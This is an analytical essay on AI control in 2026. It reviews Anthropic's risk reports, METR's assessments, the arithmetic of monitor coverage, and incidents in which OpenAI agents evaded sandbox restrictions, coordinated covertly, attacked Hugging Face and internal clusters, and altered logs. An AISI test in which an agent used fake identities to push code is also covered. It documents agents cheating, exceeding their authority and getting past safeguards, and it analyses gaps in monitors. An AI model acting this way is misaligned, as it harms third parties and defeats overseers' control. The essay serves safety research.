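These ratings show why the verdict is not a control claim. A control claim assumes that the model is scheming, so it can't rely on the ratings for motive. For a lasting rogue deployment, that leaves weak safeguards and any protection from the model's limited ability. In 2025 Anthropic counted limited ability as a moderate factor against this pathway. In 2026 it listed no moderate or strong factor besides motive, though it explained that limited ability often helps indirectly, by making simple monitoring good enough. A reader who distrusts the evidence about motive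 has much less reason to accept "very low" for this pathway.

Anthropic's argument about ability is strongest for plans with many steps. Catching a scheming model in only a handful of unambiguous attempts could lead the company to retrain it or remove it from important work, so the model would have to avoid mistakes consistently. In one test, researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task while appearing to do only its assigned work. It succeeded in 18% of attempts when a monitor could read its reasoning. If each step of a plan were that hard, the model would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding five times in a row.

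But an 18% success rate would be alarming for harm that takes only one step. The monitor didn't necessarily catch the other 82% of runs, because a run also counts as a failure if the model can't complete the side task. Anthropic told METR privately that the test had methodological problems and that the true success rate was probably lower. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

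### What the monitors saw

In both reports, Anthropic's main automated monitor watched Claude Code, the tool that staff most often used to let Claude edit files and run commands. The monitor could flag only activity that reached it. The reports give alert figures as orders of magnitude.

| | Pilot, summer 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff whose use the monitor covered | over 90% | over 90% |
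| Edits and commands that triggered a check | 10% | at least 10% |
| Alerts per week | 10 | 10,000, before filtering |
| Recall on the larger sets of test cases | 50% and 70% | 91%, 98% and 100% |

Coverage was better than 10% suggests, because each check included the earlier actions in the same session. If the monitor chose each action independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one check in a session of k actions would be

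1 − 0.9^k.

The chance of at least one check is 10% for a single action, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. Long sessions would almost always get some scrutiny, but a check partway through can't cover what the agent does afterwards.

In the first week that Anthropic's staff used Opus 4, a monitor reviewed over 95% of about 15,000 sessions, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. This is a sensible way to find clumsy behaviour in a new model, but it is less useful against a scheming model that waits for a better opportunity.

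The two sets of recall figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic measured the 2025 figures with a threshold that flagged about 0.1% of ordinary traffic. The threshold it used in practice was stricter, flagging roughly 10 actions in 50,000, or 0.02%, so recall in real use was probably below 50% on similar cases. By February 2026 the company was using a better monitoring model and getting about a thousand times as many alerts, so some of the rise in recall probably came from flagging more actions.

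The newer figures also depend on staged examples. The 91% comes from 187 attempts, so recall on that kind of case could plausibly be between 86% and 94%. The most realistic test used real sessions that researchers had edited to include harmful actions. The monitor caught all five, but a monitor with a true recall of 55% would also catch all five about one time in twenty.

Someone also has to act on the cases that are caught. A second AI model filtered the 10,000 weekly alerts, and a third step summarised what was left. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had not tested the filter's recall or the whole process from end to end, so the 91% applies only to the first step.

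Anthropic admitted other gaps. Its automated monitors did not cover every internal use, and it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers beyond ordinary reporting channels. Staff often approved an agent's commands without much care because nearly all the commands were harmless. The company had put only modest effort into checking whether employees reliably reported bad behaviour, and had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would expose a misaligned model.

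In the pilot, Anthropic estimated that monitoring most internal use, with the power to interrupt an agent, could reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten. If that is right, the risk was judged "very low" while one of the most useful safeguards was still largely missing.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic changed

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its tests and the evidence behind its judgement of the model's abilities. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also completed a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to rely on, including one about whether training had discouraged the model from writing down misaligned reasoning.

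Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing about bad behaviour may learn to write about it less, and a monitor that reads its reasoning would then miss more. Anthropic revised parts of the report and blamed its first answer on internal miscommunication, which it said became clear only through METR's questions. It also said that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices.

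This is the best evidence in these reviews that outside scrutiny adds something. Anthropic's first answer was wrong, but it could have been an honest mistake. METR's checks were limited, though. METR had hoped to interview several employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but interviewed only one. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had used to train Opus 4 than the previous model.

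METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. It disagreed mainly because it thought the model might pursue misaligned goals without spelling them out in its reasoning, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic's revisions, 9 minor and 3 significant ones remained.

The review of the Opus 4.6 report went similarly. METR saw the unredacted text, asked more than two dozen questions and agreed with the overall verdict, but it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It suspected that the model could recognise artificial scenarios, and wanted Anthropic to measure how this affected the results. METR had also seen clear misbehaviour itself, including cheating in over 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks.

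METR also found the evidence about the limits of the model's abilities thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up. They may have had good reasons, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could also have put pressure on them. Even without such pressure, a survey of 16 employees is a weak basis for an upper limit on what a model can do.

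After Anthropic sent METR a revised report on March 3, 2026, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. It had objected, for instance, that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning as almost the only source of misalignment and hadn't stated clearly which abilities sabotage would require. Those revisions improved the report's argument, while raising monitoring coverage from 10% to nearly 100%, as METR advised, would improve the safeguards.

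METR also said that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence of how the model usually behaves, but poor evidence for claiming that it is controlled.

### A better-aligned model with a higher risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, rated the risk from the company's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It described the model as apparently the best-aligned Anthropic had released. But the model was also much more capable and worked more independently. It had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the risk pathways, so Anthropic couldn't rely on restricted access alone.

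In this report, Anthropic separately assessed whether the model would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed despite the safeguards. Advocates of AI control multiply these same two factors. Risk can therefore rise even as alignment improves, if the chance that an attempt succeeds grows faster than the chance of an attempt falls.

Anthropic also gave less weight to its experience with earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger than usual. While developing Mythos Preview, it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors created significant risks at the model's level of ability, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

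The verbal ratings are imprecise. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk rating in the summary of its technical report on Claude Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". Seven weeks later, it raised the rating to "low" in a new company-wide risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Because neither rating has a probability attached, an outsider can tell that Anthropic's estimate rose, but not by how much.

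The August report also covered a model that Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), this "Model 2" was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A policy of assessing models only at release would have missed it.

Monitoring had expanded by then. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that roughly half of agents' text passed through the main monitor and that researchers read about 50 sessions a week. Anthropic acknowledged that gaps remained but gave the details only in the unredacted version of the report. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its most advanced models.

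Outsiders can't tell from a description of a company's safeguards how much of its traffic they cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the same August report that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Those filters guard against misuse by people, not scheming by models, but any safeguard can work well on the traffic it checks and still miss the rest.

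### METR's assessment of four companies

Unlike METR's reviews, its Frontier Risk Report is METR's own assessment, and it covers companies instead of a single model. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access that included their internal models' raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, the pace of progress, and their own internal use and monitoring of AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public facts to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

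METR organised the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards).

On the agents' means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. The unevenness in skills helps to explain METR's main finding, because starting an unrecorded job is mostly a software problem, while keeping it running as a security team looks for it requires the skills at which the agents were weaker.

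To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests, giving little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The most likely reason for a rogue deployment at the time was therefore probably that an agent was pursuing its assigned task, for instance by taking computing power it had no permission to use.

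On opportunity, METR thought that reading agents' reasoning was likely to work, because the models' design prevented them from reasoning through many steps without writing the steps down. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company found weaknesses, though METR judged that current models would have great difficulty exploiting them.

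The rogue deployments that METR considered plausible were small and not very robust. Agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits apply only if the company already suspects something. They don't cover a small deployment that nobody is looking for, and whether anyone starts looking depends on the monitors.

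The finding is therefore much weaker than the imaginary claim about model M, that a rogue deployment is very unlikely to survive for even an hour. METR agreed with Anthropic that, for Opus 4.6, a lasting rogue deployment added little to the expected risk of catastrophe. The finding doesn't contradict this, because a small rogue deployment could be possible without being likely or catastrophic.

### What the companies could withhold

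METR reported that any company could leave the pilot before approving the use of its non-public information, and that METR would not have disclosed the departure. Readers therefore can't know whether another company started and withdrew. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published results will give too favourable a picture.

Participants could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It says that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

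METR wanted to preserve its working relationships with the companies, and this affected the text. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Each choice is defensible by itself, but a reader who commented on METR's summary thought they revealed the structural problem that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

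The companies had less power over the Frontier Risk Report than over earlier reports. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, though METR could say publicly that it was conducting the review, so a veto would have been hard to hide. The companies received a draft of the Frontier Risk Report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR stands by the report's conclusions and says that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

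### What observation can establish

Confirmed misbehaviour in real use shows that such behaviour happens, and sets a minimum for how often. Estimating the true number requires the chance of detection, which depends on coverage, recall and what people do with the alerts. Take a session of ten actions under the 10% sampling that Anthropic described. The chance that the monitor checks it at all is 65%, and the measured recall is 91%. If the later filtering and review kept half of the real cases (a guess, since Anthropic had not measured this), the overall chance of detection would be

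0.65 × 0.91 × 0.5 ≈ 30%.

Ten confirmed incidents would then suggest about 33 in total.

The number of incidents a company finds can also rise because it monitors more closely. If a company raises its coverage from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, it should find about five times as many incidents. If it finds only three times as many, its agents are probably behaving better than before. A company that publishes incident counts without coverage may mislead readers, and closer monitoring may make it look worse.

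An absence of alerts is even harder to interpret. If each sabotage attempt has an independent chance d of being detected, the chance that k attempts all go undetected is (1 − d)^k. The table gives the largest k for which this chance is at least 5%.

| Chance of detecting each attempt | Attempts that could all go unnoticed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 |
| 30% | 8 |
| 9% | 31 |

The last row corresponds to 10% coverage and 91% recall for a single action. Anthropic's monitors and employees found no actions by Opus 4.6 in real use that would have contributed significantly to any of the eight pathways. This makes frequent, clumsy sabotage unlikely but doesn't rule out a few careful attempts, and a scheming model would have good reason to make only a few.

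Companies could measure how well monitors detect incidents in real use by comparing independent sources. In its review of the pilot, METR recommended testing monitors against incidents that people had identified. Suppose staff report 20 real incidents in a month, and the monitor had already flagged 8 of them. The monitor then detects about 40% of incidents. If it flagged 30 real incidents altogether, the estimated total is 30 / 0.4, or 75, and the company knows of 42 of them.

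The true total is probably higher, because staff and monitors both notice clumsy behaviour most easily. A rough estimate would still be informative, and the data for one may already exist. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its monitors had caught some but not all of the cases in which Claude clearly did something its user had not intended, though all the known cases were harmless.

Companies will still need staged cases to test how well their monitors catch careful sabotage. METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report gives no coverage or recall for the four companies' monitors. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It could then run the same staged cases through each company's monitors and publish the results, without naming the companies if necessary. Outsiders would learn more about control from those results than from another verdict of "low" or "very low".

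## What incidents show about monitoring and containment

Unlike a staged case, where a company chooses what to test, an incident tests whichever safeguards are running, sometimes where nobody expected trouble. In 2026, OpenAI and AISI reported failures in their own research in enough detail for outsiders to see which assumptions had been wrong.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI ran its usual tests before giving a limited number of staff access to the model. It then relied on a sandbox and on controls that judged each action separately, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user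 about sensitive ones.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub, and after about an hour the model got past the restriction on outside access and posted them there. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a safeguard blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the safeguard and wrote that it was doing so, both to the user and in its reasoning.

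OpenAI says limited, monitored use exposed these problems, but doesn't say who or what noticed each one, or how quickly. OpenAI soon closed the public post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak was harmless, but if the model had posted its own weights, closing the page would have come too late.

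The controls depended on the assumption that a series of acceptable actions would produce an acceptable result. Making each check stricter can fix this, but it also interrupts more harmless tasks. A check that wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless actions will interrupt about 26% of harmless tasks with 300 actions each (1 − 0.999^300).

OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. But users may approve the work without much care, as Anthropic's staff often did. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions.

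To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine if the command hadn't timed out. OpenAI gave no numbers, and it had designed the safeguards with such misbehavior in mind. It also notes that a replayed model doesn't always misbehave again, partly because the rebuilt environment is imperfect.

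OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it said publicly that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. On the same day, its staff found evidence linking other OpenAI agents to a break-in at another company. The statement may well have been accurate, but it covered only one model under one set of monitors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

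To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off its usual protections against hacking, so it relied mainly on isolation. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access and was supposed to have no contact with the others. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

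*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

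The incident began with tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents obtained their flags, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

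Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. Some refused. The attack spread much as cheating did in Vaid's experiments, though in this incident nobody controlled what each agent saw.

Agents also targeted OpenAI's own research computers. Agents in training had started leaving each other messages on May 12, and some had reached the internet by May 26. From July 13 to July 19, agents got into OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. The internal breach may be the more serious event for control, because an agent would need this kind of access to start a rogue deployment and keep it running.

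People noticed parts of this several times before anyone understood the whole:

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know of the board or its significance |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
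| July 5 | An alert after an outage showed that agents had taken over a shared service | OpenAI repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, and made the connection on July 20 |

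The alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations came 54 days after the first unintended internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier signs. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called keeping close track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

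Several of OpenAI's assumptions failed together. It had treated isolation as a property of each sandbox, but isolation depended on everything a sandbox could reach. It had also focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out a hacking test with the usual protections switched off. The response to the June alert is the most worrying failure, because better detection would not have fixed it. The monitoring tool worked and staff found the message board, but the run continued. In the claim tree for model M, the sub-claim that staff stop a job soon after an alert would have been false.

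OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans and made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. But OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so the monitors might do worse on an unfamiliar kind. OpenAI also found that, in this test, the software and instructions it uses for customers can reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This matters for everyday safety, but a claim that agents are controlled has to hold even if they disobey.

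The logs may also be unreliable. Some agents altered parts of their own records, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive, but Wijk and colleagues found small, obvious alterations in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may concern different records, but a company that relies on a monitor needs to know which records agents can change.

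By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It now requires monitors that read agents' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It has also placed risky work in more strongly isolated sandboxes and begun using its own models to test the sandbox boundaries.

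### AISI's own test

The third incident happened at AISI, whose job is to find such behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes the simulated-network test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It used sandboxes to separate the agents from its other systems, but gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Otherwise, it relied on the agents staying within the task and on general security monitoring.

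In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents on the same task, and later agents used what it had left. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

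AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on the morning of July 28. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. That is a good response time measured from the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. A claim like the one about M counts time from the start of a rogue deployment, so it would have failed by about three days.

No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to attack AISI's systems, so the incident doesn't refute AISI's claim of isolation. But AISI wrongly assumed that agents with internet access would use it only for their task. It had accepted the risk of other uses with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

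Some tasks contained errors that made them look unsolvable by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is introducing monitors that can block actions during a test. It is also checking that tasks are solvable and reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

### Pauses and the price of monitoring

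On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend monitoring.

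In the new monitoring, simple detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI says the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If those models used half of a company's computing power, monitoring them would take another 10% of the total. That is similar to the 10% of a company's resources that Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who advocate control, roughly estimated for all control measures.

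Using monitors doesn't guarantee that the model reasoning they check is truthful. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The same article reports that Anthropic had argued days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

The improvements did not prevent another failure. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service, although it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that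 a kill switch also failed.

OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. In July, the company had restarted its hacking evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service. A written assumption probably made the later decision easier, because nobody had to work out whether the failure mattered to the safety argument.

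On October 23, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, described how the company had its strongest models attack the new containment. The models found ways out of sandboxes, routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for a red team to find these weaknesses than for an agent in training to find them, but their number gives reason to doubt that the red team found them all.

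OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Most of the delay comes before that order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. If each step took the full time allowed, the agent would run for an hour and 35 seconds after the concern surfaced, slightly longer than the claim about M permits. At the average rate on July's message board, agents could exchange over 500 messages in that time.

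### Did control fail, or was it missing?

The incidents can seem to refute control. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July, and an agent got past its restrictions again after a pause meant to strengthen them. These agents were mostly trying to pass a test. If one of the richest developers can't contain them, it seems unlikely to contain a more capable model that is scheming and can wait for its best opportunity.

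*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

Defenders of control can reply that the incidents show what happens without it, because the safeguards fell far below the standard it requires. Neither OpenAI nor AISI describes running a control evaluation before its July incident. OpenAI's best monitors were off, AISI had no monitor built for its test, and OpenAI let a run continue after staff had found its message board.

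The reply is convincing for the events of July, but if someone could say after any failure that the safeguards weren't good enough, no incident would ever count against control. Its advocates need to say in advance which incidents would. It would be fair to count a case where an agent defeats safeguards that had passed a serious control evaluation, while monitors covered the run and staff had the authority to stop it. The September failure came closer to this than the July ones, because OpenAI had written down its safety argument and expanded its monitoring. A similar failure under the October containment, which OpenAI's strongest models had already attacked, would be much stronger evidence against control for models of this ability.

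Even if the method is sound, companies may not apply it well. The agents in July were easy for a monitor to detect and left much more evidence than a scheming agent would. They overloaded a service until it failed, filled a message board and wrote down their plans, yet it took weeks for anyone to stop them.

OpenAI retired the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, which fits Shlegeris and Greenblatt's prediction about how developers react when they catch a model misbehaving. But OpenAI retrained the long-running model and put it back into use, so developers can also respond by fixing a model and quickly using it again.

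### From a single case to a failure rate

One case is enough to refute a claim that allows no exceptions. The claim that agents in a certain sandbox can't reach the internet is false once a single agent does, even if thousands of others never did. A strict claim about probability also suffers badly. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in a company's claim that the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000 per quarter, and thinks that otherwise it is 1 in 10. If an escape happens in the first quarter, the reader's confidence in the claim should fall to

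(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 8%.

The same case is weak evidence of how often escapes happen, because outsiders don't know how many comparable runs there were or how many escapes went unnoticed. Three known failures would mean a rate of 3 in a million if companies had done a million such runs and found every failure, but 3 in 1,000 if they had done 10,000 runs and found only one failure in ten.

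AISI's incident comes closest to giving a rate of unsanctioned actions, because its staff reviewed all 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined, which is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. But later agents used what an earlier one had left, so the runs weren't fully independent.

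The Hugging Face figures are harder to use in this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. Since the agents recruited and influenced each other, the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200. If a single agent had behaved differently on the first evening, the total might have been very different.

Causes are also hard to separate in case reports. In July, an unusually persistent model faced impossible tasks under weak monitoring, with other agents offering help. OpenAI found that agents using more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and it suspects that training agents to work in teams taught them to look for each other. Both explanations are reasonable, but measuring how much each contributed would require an experiment.

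Investigators also see only part of an incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To check whether the set was complete, they picked 100 random messages from the board and searched for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

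Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The researchers did not catch it lying, but could not rule this out. The main findings about numbers and motive are probably sound, since they rest on a large volume of open messages. Finer judgements about how deceptive the agents were deserve less confidence.

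The agreed scope left out the earlier events in training, the intrusion into OpenAI's own computers and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of much of what matters most about monitoring and containment, although the company says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

METR wants future investigations to go further and establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, which may be longer than either of OpenAI's pauses.

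## Who must produce the evidence, who checks it and who decides

A developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own agents, and loses time and money whenever that evidence counts against a model. In late September 2026, during its pause after a containment failure, OpenAI published guidelines for handling this conflict of interest internally.

### OpenAI's rules for its own training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star" because safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

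Earlier company policies depended mostly on what a model could do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. All the policies METR studied for the first version, in 2024, used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's new guidelines apply to any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model has reached a threshold. That suits control better, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

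*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by 卜, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's procedure from outside the company. The safety argument must cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone other than its author then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and separately assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

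Letting any one reviewer veto a run stops more flawed runs than requiring a majority to object. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. A majority rule would stop the flawed run 50% of the time, while individual vetoes would stop it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Individual vetoes also stop more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound runs, about 14% of sound runs face a veto. But all three reviewers work for the same company and read the same documents, so they will tend to miss the same flaws.

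Another rule pauses a training run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This would help if the on-call engineer were asleep. It would probably not have helped on June 27, when staff followed up an alert, found the agents' message board and advised that the run could continue. The guidelines separately require the company to start its plan for pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security vulnerability. An unexpected channel between supposedly isolated agents would surely count, provided the argument had stated their isolation as an assumption.

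The guidelines also require OpenAI to keep agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. According to 卜, the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

After investigating a severe misalignment incident, OpenAI is supposed to publish its findings, a post-mortem and the changes it has made. It should notify affected third parties as soon as possible. The safety documents go to internal oversight bodies and to auditors, who should have enough access to verify them. The public would therefore learn why a run went wrong, but might never see the argument reviewers relied on when they approved it.

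OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them. Publishing the number of vetoes, with the reasons, would be an easy way to show that the reviewers sometimes use their veto.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about its overall estimate of risk, including the risk from a model it used only internally. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further restraints in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This gives testers some time, but doesn't by itself determine which results would extend the wait or who could require an extension.

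Separately from its control roadmap, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews in September 2025 to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. These reviews depend on a capability threshold, so they might not cover a model that is persistent but less capable.

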